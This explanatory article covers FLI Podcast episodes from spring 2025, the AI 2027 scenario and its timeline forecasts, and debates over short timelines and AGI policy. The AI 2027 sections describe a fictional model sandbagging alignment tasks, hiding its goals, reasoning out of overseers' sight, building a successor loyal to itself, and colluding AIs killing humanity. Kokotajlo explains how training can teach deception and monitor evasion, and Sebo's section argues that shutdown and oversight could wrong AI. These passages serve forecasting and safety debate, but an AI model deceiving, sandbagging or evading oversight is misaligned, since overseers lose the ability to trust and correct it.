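# The FLI Podcast, April to June 2025: AI 2027, short timelines and the fight over state AI laws

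## The podcast, its ten episodes and its publisher's position on AGI

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is a roughly weekly series of long interviews about powerful technologies and their dangers, mainly artificial intelligence. Its publisher, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that makes grants, runs educational outreach and lobbies the United Nations, the US government and European Union institutions. FLI wrote the Asilomar AI Principles, one of the earliest sets of rules proposed for the field. In March 2023 it published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, but no leading company did so.

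Gus Docker, who studied philosophy and computer science in Copenhagen, hosts and directs the show for the Future of Life Institute (FLI). In each episode he talks to one guest for an hour or more, and he argues back. His own suggestions tend to be close to the institute's, but his guests' often aren't, and at least one guest is trying to build what FLI wants to prevent.

The FLI Podcast released ten episodes between 4 April and 27 June 2025. In the same months, a group of forecasters published AI 2027, a scenario of very fast AI progress, and Congress debated a ten-year moratorium on the enforcement of state AI laws.

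### Terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches capable humans at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that is better than the best humans at every cognitive task, as well as faster and cheaper.

Timelines are estimates of when a given level of AI will arrive. On the podcast, "short" timelines meant roughly two to five years. Takeoff is the period from AI that can automate AI research to superintelligence. Its speed is a separate question, since takeoff could be quick even if AGI comes late.

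A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, measured by how many hours the task would take a skilled person. An AI with a one-hour horizon at 50 percent completes about half of the tasks that would take a skilled person an hour.

### The ten episodes

| Date (2025) | Guest | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 4 April | Steven Byrnes, AI safety researcher | AGI that works like the brain |
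| 11 April | Allison Duettmann, head of the Foresight Institute | Centralised and decentralised AI |
| 25 April | Jeffrey Ding, political scientist | China's AI strategy |
| 9 May | Zvi Mowshowitz, writer on AI | AI agents and the pace of progress |
| 16 May | Jeff Sebo, philosopher | Consciousness in AI |
| 23 May | Ben Goertzel, AI researcher | Routes to AGI and superintelligence |
| 6 June | Michael Nielsen, physicist | Dangerous knowledge and AI |
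| 13 June | Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, writer on AI safety | Benchmarks and the companies' aims |
| 20 June | Ed Newton-Rex, composer and campaigner | Copyright and training data |
| 27 June | Daniel Susskind, economist | Work and the economy |

FLI announced none of these episodes as being about AI 2027 or the moratorium. Duettmann, Goertzel and Nielsen never mention either by name. Duettmann came nearest when she mentioned forecasts and fictional scenarios with timelines of two to five years. She said that most of them ended with power in one place, under either a rogue AI or a world government. But she dated them to "a few months ago", and her episode appeared only days after AI 2027, so she probably had earlier scenarios in mind. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the work on AI 2027, came on the show on 3 July, two days after the Senate struck the moratorium.

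### Five guests on who builds AI, and at whose cost

Goertzel has worked on AGI for decades and helped to popularise the term. In the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, he claimed that large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could take over about 95 percent of human jobs, a figure he called hand-wavy, and still not amount to AGI. By AGI he means a system that generalises beyond its experience as people do, which he thinks most paid work doesn't require. He illustrates the distinction with a thought experiment about a model trained on all music up to 1900, which he thinks would never come up with jazz or hip hop.

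He expected the first real AGI to combine several older methods, such as logical reasoning and algorithms modelled on evolution, which researchers gave up on when computers were not powerful enough to run them properly. A language model could be one component, but not the central one. He predicted AGI around 2029, give or take a few years, and superintelligence one to three years later. He argued that superintelligence would follow quickly because an AGI would be better at programming AGI than its makers and could start by rewriting the inefficient layers of software it runs on. Its own caution about changing itself would be the main thing slowing it down.

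If several countries or companies reach AGI at about the same time, none will proceed that cautiously unless it trusts the others to do the same. Goertzel's solution is for the first AGI to be open and decentralised, with values shaped by many people. He expects that resources would then flow to it and the closed projects would fall behind. His own project, OpenCog Hyperon, aims to build such an AGI. But his solution depends on the open project coming first, and he gave little reason to expect it to beat much richer rivals. He admitted that his optimism is closer to spiritual intuition than analysis.

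Duettmann also wants control of advanced AI spread among many parties, but she argues for it on ethical grounds. In the Future of Life Institute's *How Will We Cooperate with AIs? (with Allison Duettmann)*, she said that moral progress has come from groups trying out different ways of living, and that a single company or government in control of advanced AI could make its own values permanent. She would rather have institutions in which people (and eventually AIs) with different goals can still make deals. Her model is "Paretotopia", an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler and the computer scientist Mark Miller, in which society moves by steps that leave at least one party better off and nobody worse off. AI could make such steps much more common, because a trusted software agent could search the world for deals for its owner, negotiate the terms and help enforce them, all of which takes people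 too much time today.

Duettmann did not deny that decentralised AI also puts dangerous abilities within reach of more people. Her remedy draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield's idea of regulatory markets. Developers and governments would agree on which capabilities are too dangerous to build, then check one another with cryptographic tools that let a company prove one fact about a model without handing over the model. She cited as a precedent ThinThread, a surveillance prototype that the US National Security Agency dropped. It encrypted telephone data so that even analysts could not read it until a tripwire went off.

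Nielsen's concern would remain even if every AI did exactly as its owner asked. He argued in the Future of Life Institute's *Could Powerful AI Break Our Fragile World? (with Michael Nielsen)* that a deep enough understanding of nature always brings the power to destroy as well as to build. The neutron was discovered thirteen years before the bombing of Hiroshima, and he thinks the physicists who found it were just playing a wonderful game. An AI that speeds up science will lead to more such discoveries, and some could be cheap enough for one person to use.

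Nielsen concludes from this that alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, cannot make AI safe by itself, because safety depends on a system's whole environment as well as on the model. He also thinks alignment work has sped up the race, because training chatbots on human ratings of their answers made them pleasant enough to sell, which brought in money. Events did happen in that order, but he did not estimate how much later the money would have come without that technique. He would put the effort into a system's environment instead, for example into computer security and systems that watch for new biological threats. He has also come to support openly downloadable models, as long as private ones exist, because outsiders can then test for dangers without asking a company's permission.

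Sebo's episode, the Future of Life Institute's *Will Future AIs Be Conscious? (with Jeff Sebo)* (2025), covered how one might measure consciousness in AI and whether concern for AI systems conflicts with protecting people from them. According to Prism's *Jeff Sebo* (2025), he holds that moral concern should not depend on species or on the material a mind runs on, and that AI welfare is already a serious issue. In a paper with the philosopher Robert Long, he argues that a being deserves some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it is conscious, and that some AI systems will meet that test by 2030. This can conflict with safety because ordinary precautions, such as watching a system constantly, rewriting its goals and switching it off, would seriously wrong the system if it can suffer.

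Newton-Rex speaks for people whom AI already affects. He resigned from the AI company Stability AI and founded Fairly Trained, which certifies models built on licensed data, as discussed in the Future of Life Institute's *Will AI Companies Respect Creators' Rights? (with Ed Newton-Rex)* (2025). His central complaint in *How AI Models Steal Creative Work* (2024) is that AI companies pay up to a million dollars for an engineer and up to a billion for the computing behind a model, yet expect the creative work they train on for free. He also sees harm to everyone else. According to Publishers Weekly's *Unethical AI Training Harms Creators and Society, Argues AI Pioneer*, he warned that websites are closing themselves off and that some creators have stopped publishing online, which is the opposite of what copyright is for.

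### *Keep the Future Human*

FLI's position is that nobody should build AGI for now. Its executive director, the physicist Anthony Aguirre, argued for this in the essay *Keep the Future Human* in March 2025 and discussed it with Docker on 13 March, three weeks before the first of the ten episodes. In July he discussed the same argument with the interviewer Spencer Greenberg in Clearer Thinking's *AI* (2025).

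Aguirre reads the A in AGI as "autonomous". He counts a system as AGI only if it combines intelligence (how well it performs), generality (the range of things it can do) and autonomy (the ability to keep acting without human input or oversight). In July 2025 he thought developers had largely solved generality but had achieved only a little autonomy, in narrow systems. His definition is stricter than the usual one because it excludes a system that can do most cognitive work but keeps stopping for instructions.

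Aguirre singles out autonomy because he thinks it is nearly the opposite of control. A system that needs approval can work only as fast as the person approving it, but without that requirement it can run at 50 times human speed, or as 50 copies at once, too fast for any supervisor to follow. When Greenberg brought up a genie that is enormously powerful but still obeys whoever holds the lamp, Aguirre asked him to imagine an employee who thinks and moves a thousand times faster than everyone else. If the boss takes an hour to answer a question, the employee waits the equivalent of six weeks, so even a loyal one would start making decisions alone.

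Aguirre distinguishes safety from control. Parents keep their children safe without being controlled by them, and an employee may follow orders while disagreeing with all of them. He thinks superintelligence could at best be safe in the way parents are, because people could no more control it than a fern could control General Motors. It would therefore have to share human aims, and nobody has settled whose aims those would be.

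His alternative is to start from a problem and build only what it requires, which usually means one or two of the properties. He gave the first three examples below. The other three apply his definition to familiar kinds of system.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence | AGI in Aguirre's sense? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Low | Low | Very high | No |
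| Self-driving car | High | Low | Moderate | No |
| Personal assistant | Low | High | Moderate | No |
| Chess engine | Only within the game | Very low | Very high | No |
| Chatbot | Low | High | High | No |
| Autonomous research agent | High | High | High | Yes |

The chess engine is easy to place because it beats every human at chess and can do nothing else. The chatbot is harder, because its place in the table depends on how people use it. Greenberg described connecting a language model to his email and bank account, telling it to make money and going to bed. The same model that answered questions that afternoon now acts alone for hours and could take 20,000 steps that nobody reviews. So the line Aguirre wants to draw often runs between two uses of one product, and a regulator who looked only at the model would miss it. A research agent that picks its own experiments and works for days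 without a check-in is clearly past that line.

The car is a weaker example than he suggested, because earlier in the same conversation he had said that driving turned out not to be so narrow, which is part of why it proved hard. He also granted that some narrow skills may only come from general systems. For example, nobody knows how to build a system that writes good poetry but can't write essays.

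Greenberg pointed out that companies have a strong incentive to combine all three properties because that makes the most money. The cost of computing does push firms towards smaller models for simple jobs, but Aguirre agreed that the market will not stop by itself, which is why he proposes the rules in the essay.

- **Limits on computing power.** Aguirre would cap the training of any model at 10²⁷ operations and the running of it at 10²⁰ operations per second. The second figure is roughly the peak output of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and a cluster working at that rate would use up the training allowance in about four months.
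- **Strict liability.** Developers of systems that combine all three properties would owe damages for harm without anyone having to prove negligence. Systems that lack one of the properties would face lighter rules.
- **Graded safety rules.** Requirements would rise with the number of properties in which a system is strong. A system strong in all three would need government approval before training began, and anything above the caps would be illegal until countries agreed to raise them.

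The podcast's own guests raised good objections. One is that a country that accepted such limits might lose to one that refused. Goertzel made this point about a related plan to rebuild the world's computing so that its security could be proved. He said that if the United States slowed itself down and China or Russia did not, Washington would soon call the policy stupid. Duettmann went further, saying that the more credible an American-led checkpoint on dangerous AI became, the more reason Beijing or Moscow would have to strike before it was in place.

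Aguirre's answer follows from his view of control. If nobody can control superintelligence, the country that builds it first gains nothing, and its rivals have as much reason to hold back as it does. This argument is persuasive about superintelligence itself but weaker for the stage just before it, when a government might have a system that still obeys, is more capable than any rival's, and seems safe to develop a little further. Whether the argument holds at that stage depends on whether control fails before a country gains an advantage, and there is not much evidence either way.

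Docker asked Duettmann how a company could prove that it had no second training run in the background, and they agreed that this was an unsolved technical problem. Aguirre relies on hardware to prevent such cheating. Frontier training takes huge numbers of specialised chips from very few manufacturers, so governments can keep count of them, and chipmakers could build in features that report how a chip is used or shut it off. These measures should catch a giant data centre but would be less effective against a project spread over many small ones.

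Better algorithms are probably the most serious problem for the caps. If the computing power needed for a given ability halves every year, then after three years a developer can do within the limit what would once have taken eight times as much. Goertzel goes further and expects an AGI to reach superintelligence by improving its software alone. Aguirre concedes part of this, telling Clearer Thinking that computing power is the way to prevent a runaway "at least in the short term". Liability and the graded rules depend on what a system can do, so they would still cover an efficient one if someone noticed it in time.

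FLI has since simplified its demand. Its Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. The statement has no thresholds or tiers and does not cover AGI short of superintelligence, which probably made it easier to sign. FLI said the statement's supporters included AI researchers, faith leaders, national security staff and actors. In 2026 Aguirre returned to the other half of his argument, what to build instead, with the series *A Better Path for AI*. According to FLI's summary, he opposes the race to replace people and argues for purpose-built tools under human control, with accountability for their makers and cooperation between countries.

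## The AI 2027 scenario and the forecast behind it

AI 2027 is a month-by-month story of how AI companies might build superintelligence by the end of 2027 and what might follow. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published it on 3 April 2025 with research supplements that give numerical estimates for the main steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the work, and Eli Lifland and Thomas Larsen wrote most of it with him. Romeo Dean forecast computing power and security, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the drafts to make them more engaging.

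The group wrote one period at a time, asking what would happen next, and threw out early versions. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, they also ran about 25 tabletop exercises and took comments from more than 100 people. In an exercise, around ten players took roles such as the US president, China's leader or the head of an AI company, and said month by month what they would do. The group dropped some plot turns during this process. In one draft, the United States crippled China's AI project with cyberattacks, but the group cut this after deciding that China would have tightened its security by then.

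Kokotajlo had used the method in August 2021 to write a shorter scenario, in which he foresaw US controls on chip exports and $100 million training runs. In the Future of Life Institute's *Why the AI Race Ends in Disaster (with Daniel Kokotajlo)*, he said his biggest mistake was expecting social media to split into political camps faster than it did. People could do it and had reasons to, but they took longer. AI 2027 relies on the same kind of reasoning about companies and governments, so its timeline could be too short for the same reason.

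The year in the title was the authors' single most likely year for AGI, but their medians (the dates they thought as likely to be too early as too late) were somewhat later. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the team tried to get the large points right, then filled in details it knew were individually unlikely. He gave perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that AI systems would end up with the particular goals in the story.

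### The story and its two endings

OpenBrain, a fictional American company, builds AI mainly to speed up its own research. In early 2026 its algorithms improve 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI. By January 2027 a model called Agent-2 has raised this multiplier to three, and in February China steals the model. In March OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, Agent-3, which works faster than the best programmers and is cheap enough to run in many copies. The company runs 200,000 of them, equal to 50,000 top programmers working at 30 times normal speed. Research goes only about four times as fast as it would without AI, because coding is only part of research.

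Agent-3 has also stopped reasoning in English. Earlier models reason in text that people can read, but Agent-3 feeds long lists of numbers back into itself. These lists can hold more than a thousand times as much information as text, and people can't easily interpret them. Its successor, Agent-4, is better at AI research than any human by September, and its goals differ from those the company tried to give it.

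OpenBrain's staff find indirect signs of this. Agent-4 does better at some alignment tasks when researchers add random noise to it, as if it had been doing them badly on purpose. Probes of its internal activity also detect thoughts of deception and takeover at odd moments. In October someone leaks a memo about these signs to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while China is two months behind.

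The story splits at this vote, which goes 6–4 in both endings but in opposite directions. In the race ending of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that hide the warning signs. Agent-4 then designs a successor loyal to itself, which gradually wins the trust of the government and the army. The American and Chinese AIs later make a peace deal that serves only themselves, and in 2030 the system they create together kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

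In the slowdown ending, the committee cuts the link between Agent-4's copies, brings in outside researchers and eventually shuts the system down. OpenBrain replaces it with Safer-1, which reasons in English. Research slows considerably, because Agent-4 could multiply its pace by 70 and Safer-1 can multiply it by only 20. Safer-1 is still misaligned at first, but it can't plan much without writing the plan where people will read it. To protect its lead, the US government gives OpenBrain most of its American rivals' computing power.

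The authors do not recommend the slowdown ending as a plan. Lifland told AXRP that they had tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but could not make the politics realistic. He agreed that humanity gets luckier in the slowdown than it should expect to. Kokotajlo thinks in reality there would be a series of such choices in about a year, and that the people in charge would nearly always pick the faster design.

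### When a superhuman coder might arrive

In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. Kokotajlo told the Future of Life Institute that the story was basically finished when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a study in March 2025 whose results roughly fitted it. He and his coauthors then used the study in their published case for the date. METR measured how long skilled people took to complete a set of software tasks, had AI models attempt the same tasks, and worked out each model's time horizon at 50 percent success. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) reports a doubling time of only about three and a half months since 2024, though that figure rests on few models. At 80 percent success, the horizon is about five times shorter, and for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time,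 it was 15 minutes.

METR's tasks are tidier than most real work, which affects what the trend can show. Nikola Jurkovic, Lifland's co-author, compared METR's results on neater and messier tasks. Among tasks of under an hour, the best model succeeded less often on the messier ones than an older model had on the neater ones 15 months earlier.

Lifland and Jurkovic extended the trend until it reached the horizon they thought a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic put this at six weeks of work. Lifland chose ten years, partly to allow for the difference between METR's tasks and real ones. Both started from a doubling time of 4.5 months, but Lifland gave a 45 percent probability, and Jurkovic 40 percent, to each doubling being faster than the last.

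On the podcast, Kokotajlo said that each doubling was 15 percent easier, but the published model uses 10 percent. The higher figure comes from an illustrative graph in the scenario. The authors replaced the graph in December 2025 because they had generated its curve incorrectly.

Either figure has a strange consequence. If the first doubling takes *d* months and each later one takes 15 percent less, all the doublings together take

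*d* × (1 + 0.85 + 0.85² + …) = *d* / 0.15 ≈ 6.7*d*.

This sum has infinitely many doublings but a finite total, so the horizon becomes infinite on a fixed date. At 10 percent the total is 10*d*. The table shows the effect of each assumption, starting from a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 and ignoring any help AI gives to research.

| Horizon needed | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% quicker | Each doubling 15% quicker |
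|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 45 months | 29 months | 24 months |
| Ten years | 73 months | 37 months | 28 months |
| Infinite | Never | 45 months (December 2028) | 30 months (September 2027) |

On a steady trend, going from a six-week horizon to a ten-year one takes more than two years. If each doubling is 10 percent quicker than the last, it takes eight months. With that acceleration, the forecast date hardly depends on the hardest question, which is how long a horizon an AI needs to replace a programmer.

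A computational physicist who writes under a pseudonym attacked this feature in a long critique in June 2025. The date when the curve reaches infinity depends only on the first doubling time and the rate of speed-up, so starting with a much weaker AI hardly delays it. Someone had rerun the model with a starting horizon of 15 billionths of a second instead of 15 minutes, and the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still 2026, with a median of 2035. The critic also drew a different accelerating curve that fitted METR's eleven data points equally well. It gave a horizon of a few months in 2030, by which time the forecast's type of curve had already reached infinity.

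Lifland and Jurkovic had given two reasons to expect acceleration. The recent doublings were faster, and for people, going from one-month to two-month tasks seems a smaller step than going from one-day to two-day tasks. The critic replied that the recent speed-up could be a one-off, and that AI learns from examples, which are much scarcer for long projects.

Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded several errors, including the misleading graph, and paid the critic $500. They agreed that their choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but found the alternative less plausible. They argued that the case for acceleration is strongest at very long horizons, since someone who can manage a 100-year project probably needs few new skills for a 1,000-year one. They said their model gave more than a 10 percent chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 even with no built-in acceleration.

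That reply defends 2027 as a possibility, but the critic was right that the data cannot show which curve is right. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* says that a straight line on a graph is a great place for a forecast to start. Most of what the project added to METR's line was judgment.

Lifland put more weight on another model. It starts from the point when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research engineering tasks, and adds time for each remaining difference between those tasks and a real job. For example, he allowed about three months for learning to handle large codebases and six for learning to work without automatic feedback. Forecasters from the company FutureSearch used the same list and allowed 11 and 18 months. Their median from this model was 2032, against Lifland's 2028 and Jurkovic's 2027. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027 not so fast* describes some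 of what such lists can miss. Even on a well-defined project, a team of agents has to work out which approach to try first, which agent does what, and how to put the pieces together.

### From coder to superintelligence

Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) modeled takeoff separately in *Takeoff Forecast*, counting it from the superhuman coder. They first guessed how many years human researchers would need for each step without AI help or additional computing power. They then divided each guess by the AI R&D multiplier, which is how many times faster research goes with AI than without it.

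The first milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do everything the best human researcher can, but faster and more cheaply. The second is a superintelligent AI researcher, which is ahead of the best human researcher by twice as much as the best is ahead of a typical one.

| Step | Years with humans only | Multiplier, start to end | Time at starting multiplier | Time at final multiplier |
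|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 | 10 months | 2 months |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 | 9 months | 4 weeks |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 | 5 months | 2½ weeks |

The multiplier rises during each step, so the answer lies between the last two columns. The model's median for the whole takeoff was about a year, but the guesses behind it are extremely wide. The 80 percent range for the 95-year step ran from 2.4 years to a million, and the range for the arrival of superintelligence ran from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo told the Future of Life Institute that he would not put too much weight on these numbers. He prefers guessing about ordinary science because people have seen it happen.

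A multiplier of 2,000 does not mean that every trend speeds up 2,000 times. Suppose the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 halves every year. At 100 times that pace, it would halve about every four days, but researchers might run out of improvements after only five to ten halvings. They would reach the same limits as at the original pace, but within weeks.

Docker objected that a shortage of computing power would hold this back, because better AI needs more chips and chip factories take time to build. Kokotajlo answered that the human-only estimates already assume a fixed stock of chips, so the comparison is fair. He also thinks existing chips are enough for superintelligence. He argued that the mathematician John von Neumann had an ordinary-sized brain and learned from far less data than a chatbot does, so much better algorithms must be possible.

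Von Neumann's brain is good evidence that such algorithms exist, but we can infer little from it about how quickly anyone would find them. Researchers find algorithms by running experiments, which also need chips. *Takeoff Forecast* allows for this by assuming that coding gets about 100 times faster but research overall only five times faster. The authors admit that they don't know the right figure. If a shortage of experiments kept the multiplier at five throughout, the 19-year step would take almost four years and the 95-year step would take 19 years. The forecast of a one-year takeoff therefore depends heavily on AI choosing experiments much better than people do, not just writing code faster.

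The speed of the takeoff determines who would be able to react. Kokotajlo said that in a two-month takeoff, the president might not know that AI had taken over AI research until superintelligence existed. In a takeoff of several years, the public could follow the progress, rival companies would reach similar levels, and whistleblowers would have time to speak.

### Why the warning signs might not help

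Kokotajlo expects the AI in such a takeoff to be misaligned because companies train it by judging its behaviour and cannot see what it believes. A trainer who wants honesty will sometimes misjudge what is true, and so punish true statements and reward false ones. The system then learns to say what the trainer will accept. When it behaves well, it may share its maker's goals, or it may have other goals and be cooperating only until it has more power.

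He compared this to car safety. Most faults in a new car show up in basic tests, and when one does not, the maker can recall the car, even if people have died. If a misaligned AI hides its goals while doing the alignment research, nobody gets that second chance. Companies will use older models to watch newer ones, but they will be tempted to train against any bad behaviour they catch, which may teach the AI when it can misbehave without being caught. By then, both the AI and the managers, who want to move faster, will want the warnings to go away.

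The scenario is slightly more hopeful than this, since OpenBrain's researchers catch Agent-4, though the committee may fail to act. The authors say in a note that such scheming could very plausibly go undetected. Kokotajlo considers alignment solvable, but he thinks the useful techniques will make AI slower or less capable and that companies in a race won't accept that.

His main proposal is transparency. He wants companies to publish how capable their internal systems are, what goals they are trying to give those systems, and why they believe the training works. He estimates that only about 700 people in the world have spent a year or more on aligning very advanced AI, and each company employs a small fraction of them. If companies published these documents, the others could look for mistakes. He also wants companies to disclose who can give the AI orders, because otherwise a chief executive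 could secretly direct an army of superintelligences. Publishing would also give information to rivals and China, and he expects companies to cite this as their reason for refusing.

### How the forecast has changed

When asked what would show he was wrong, Kokotajlo named a slowdown on benchmarks of long, independent work, especially METR's. If progress on these levelled off, his timelines would lengthen dramatically. He also described a case that would be harder to spot, in which AI can code by itself for months but still can't replace programmers because it is good only at tasks a computer can check. He thought this was possible but unlikely.

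In the same episode, three months after AI 2027 came out, he said that 2028 or even 2029 was now a better guess than 2027. Lifland had corrected the timelines models in May, mainly to allow for diminishing returns to research. His median for the superhuman coder had moved from August 2027 to February 2029 in the horizon model, and from December 2028 to March 2030 in the other model. Lifland and Jurkovic later disclosed a coding error that had overstated AI's early help to research and made the median about nine months too early.

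On 31 December 2025 the group replaced both timelines models and the takeoff model with the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Its main milestone is the automated coder, the point at which a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo's median for this milestone was then late 2029. Lifland's median for AGI was 2035, up from 2033 in July.

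The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder earlier, to mid-2028, and Lifland's by a similar amount. Another update later in 2026 shortened the group's timelines slightly further. Within a year, the authors had added about two years to their forecast and then removed more than one. These shifts were still smaller than the initial gap between Lifland's forecast and FutureSearch's.

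Kokotajlo had said that a slowdown would be the clearest evidence against his forecast, but the AI Futures Project's later estimates do not show one. Kokotajlo put the current doubling time for AI time horizons at 4 months and Lifland put it at 4.5, about the same as in April 2025. These estimates support the faster of METR's two trends. It remains unclear whether the doublings will keep getting faster, or whether long horizons on tidy tasks are enough to replace programmers.

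In 2026 the group also published a scenario called *AI 2040: Plan A*. Kokotajlo had told Docker that some of his colleagues were writing a branch about what should happen rather than what they expected, and the title suggests that this is the result. AI 2027 put the superhuman coder in March 2027, and its lead author's median for a similar milestone is now about a year later.

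## The guests' arguments for and against short timelines

AI 2027 is one version of a general case for short timelines. That case has four premises: AI's test scores show real ability, current methods can reach AGI, AI that can do AI research would soon supply whatever is still missing, and AI that powerful would quickly change the world. Guests on the podcast disputed all four. Someone who rejects any one premise has a reason to expect change to be slower, though not always safer.

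### Test scores and messy work

Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse set out the arguments for and against short timelines in June 2025 in *Why do people disagree about when powerful AI will arrive?*, an essay for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI. She discussed it in the Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *AI Timelines and Human Psychology (with Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse)*. AI models' test scores were rising fast. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions that specialists wrote to be at the edge of human knowledge. OpenAI's o1 model got 8 percent of them right, and its successor o3 got 20 percent a few months later.

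But such tests consist of questions with answers that are easy to check. AI companies can train a model on questions like these by trial and error, because a computer can score every attempt. In a real job, the tasks overlap, the feedback is mixed, and much depends on things nobody has written down. Hastings-Woodhouse gave the example of an email following up on a talk with a colleague. A model writes good emails, but by the time she had explained what she and her colleague had discussed that week and the week before, she could have written the email herself.

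She still leaned towards short timelines. Messy tasks are hard to score, so the evidence will always come mostly from tidy ones, and she thought it would be very odd if AI improved so quickly at software and at nothing else. She also worries more about catastrophe than about jobs, and an AI could do great damage before it could replace an office worker. Docker replied that people do most large things through institutions such as companies and armies, so an AI that can't do the jobs inside them would struggle to compete with them. That is a good point about an AI acting alone, but it matters less if a person is using the AI to do harm, since the person can supply the missing skills.

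A better standard for messy work is whether someone would want to use the result. A researcher at the research group Epoch AI estimated when AI would meet this standard on tasks from his own job, such as rebuilding the web interface for an economic model with more than forty parameters. He added that his forecasts did not mean he expected to lose his job by early 2029. One person's forecasts are weaker evidence than test results, but his cover the kind of work that most tests leave out, and he distinguishes doing a task from doing a job.

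Zvi Mowshowitz thought the main problem was reliability. In the Future of Life Institute's *Understanding AI Agents*, he said that an ordinary errand involves dozens or hundreds of small actions, and that failing at one often ruins the errand. He knows someone who keeps missing appointments only because they confuse east and west cross streets. He said AI agents had the same weakness and were bad at noticing it. When they played Pokémon, they got confused at the same places in the same way.

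If each step succeeds with probability *p* and the steps are independent, a task of *n* steps succeeds with probability *pⁿ*.

| Reliability of each step | Chance of completing 100 steps | Steps an agent completes half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.6% | 14 |
| 99% | 37% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 6,931 |

An agent that makes a tenth as many errors per step can handle tasks about ten times as long. Steady gains in accuracy can therefore make a useless agent useful quite suddenly. Recovering from errors helps just as much. An agent that makes one error in 100 steps but corrects nine out of ten does as well as one that makes one error in 1,000 steps and corrects none.

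Real agents don't follow this formula exactly. It implies that the time horizon at 80 percent success is about a third of the horizon at 50 percent, but METR found about a fifth. Some failures probably come from tasks that a model cannot do at all, rather than from mistakes spread evenly over the steps. Mowshowitz himself said that the errors are highly correlated.

He expected the trend to spread beyond programming, which he thought was ahead only because it has better training data and a clear way to check answers. He expected companies to pay to collect similar data for other work. An AI would learn very little from one recording of someone booking a flight, but a lot from a million. He forecast "very, very useful agents in a variety of roles" by the end of 2026.

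When he said this, in spring 2025, he used agents only for programming. For anything else, supervising the agent and fixing its errors would have taken him as long as doing the job himself. He distinguished between an agent worth using if someone checks its work and one that needs no checking. The size of that gap depends on how serious a mistake would be. Overpaying by $50 for a flight is no great loss, but a night stuck in an airport is. The gap matters more as agents multiply. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that the computing power companies are adding could support more AI agents than the United States has workers, and nobody could check the work of that many.

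### Can current methods reach AGI?

Steven Byrnes thinks foundation models (large models that learn from broad data, such as the ones behind chatbots) will never become very powerful and dangerous. He told the Future of Life Institute that they will plateau somewhere between their April 2025 abilities and that point. As an example of what they will never do, even with extra software around them, he gave founding a company and building it into a billion-dollar business.

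People hold this view for different reasons. Some are unimpressed by the models because they make strange mistakes, and expect data or computing power to run out before the models improve enough. Others, including Byrnes, have a theory of what general intelligence requires and think the design of foundation models leaves out some of it. Byrnes won't say which part, and his reasons are decent, though his silence means nobody else can examine his conclusion. If he is wrong, he sees no reason to spread the idea, and if he is right, it could help companies build AGI before anyone knows how to make it safe. He also doesn't want to draw safety researchers away from foundation models, in case those do become AGI.

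He is more open about the AI he expects instead, which would use the same basic algorithms as the human brain. Sometimes there is one best method for a job, and he suspects that the brain's way of figuring things out may be such a method. He divides the brain into two systems:

- **The learning subsystem** includes the cortex and makes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume. It starts out knowing almost nothing and learns over a lifetime to see, speak and plan.
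- **The steering subsystem** consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem. It holds inborn rules, such as getting goosebumps when cold, and supplies the rewards and punishments that shape what the learning subsystem comes to want. Part of it recognises faces and things that move like snakes, without having to learn them.

The danger is that someone will copy the learning subsystem without a good steering subsystem. Programmers would have to write a reward function, the code that defines which outcomes count as good for the AI. Rewarding a growing bank balance would clearly be a disaster, and Byrnes doesn't know of any reward function that would clearly be safe. So he studies how inborn drives produce compassion in people. Copying those drives might not be enough, because people also grow up in human bodies and families, at human speed.

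So a plateau would only delay the danger until someone worked out the brain's algorithms, and no one knows how long that would take.

By mid-2025, the models' record had already weakened the argument that AI progress would plateau because the models are unimpressive. Hastings-Woodhouse notes in an essay for BlueDot Impact that GPT-2 struggled to write a coherent paragraph in 2019. Six years later, models were beating human experts at graduate-level science questions and excelling at competition mathematics. Memorization can't explain all of these results, because researchers keep some test questions private so the solutions don't end up in the training data.

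This doesn't refute Byrnes's own prediction, because a computer can check an answer in mathematics but not a business plan. But for him to be right, models must plateau somewhere between their current abilities and the level at which they become dangerous, and every gain in ability narrows that range.

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had recently left Epoch AI to start a company that aims to automate all work, expected slow progress for a different reason. In Dwarkesh Patel's *AGI is still 30 years away*, Besiroglu said that AI had gained about one major ability for every thousandfold increase in computing power, first game playing, then language, then reasoning. Several abilities were still missing, such as staying coherent over long projects. Erdil gave the example of Claude playing Pokémon Red, where it got stuck in a cave called Mount Moon for 48 hours even though it could probably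 tell a player how to get out.
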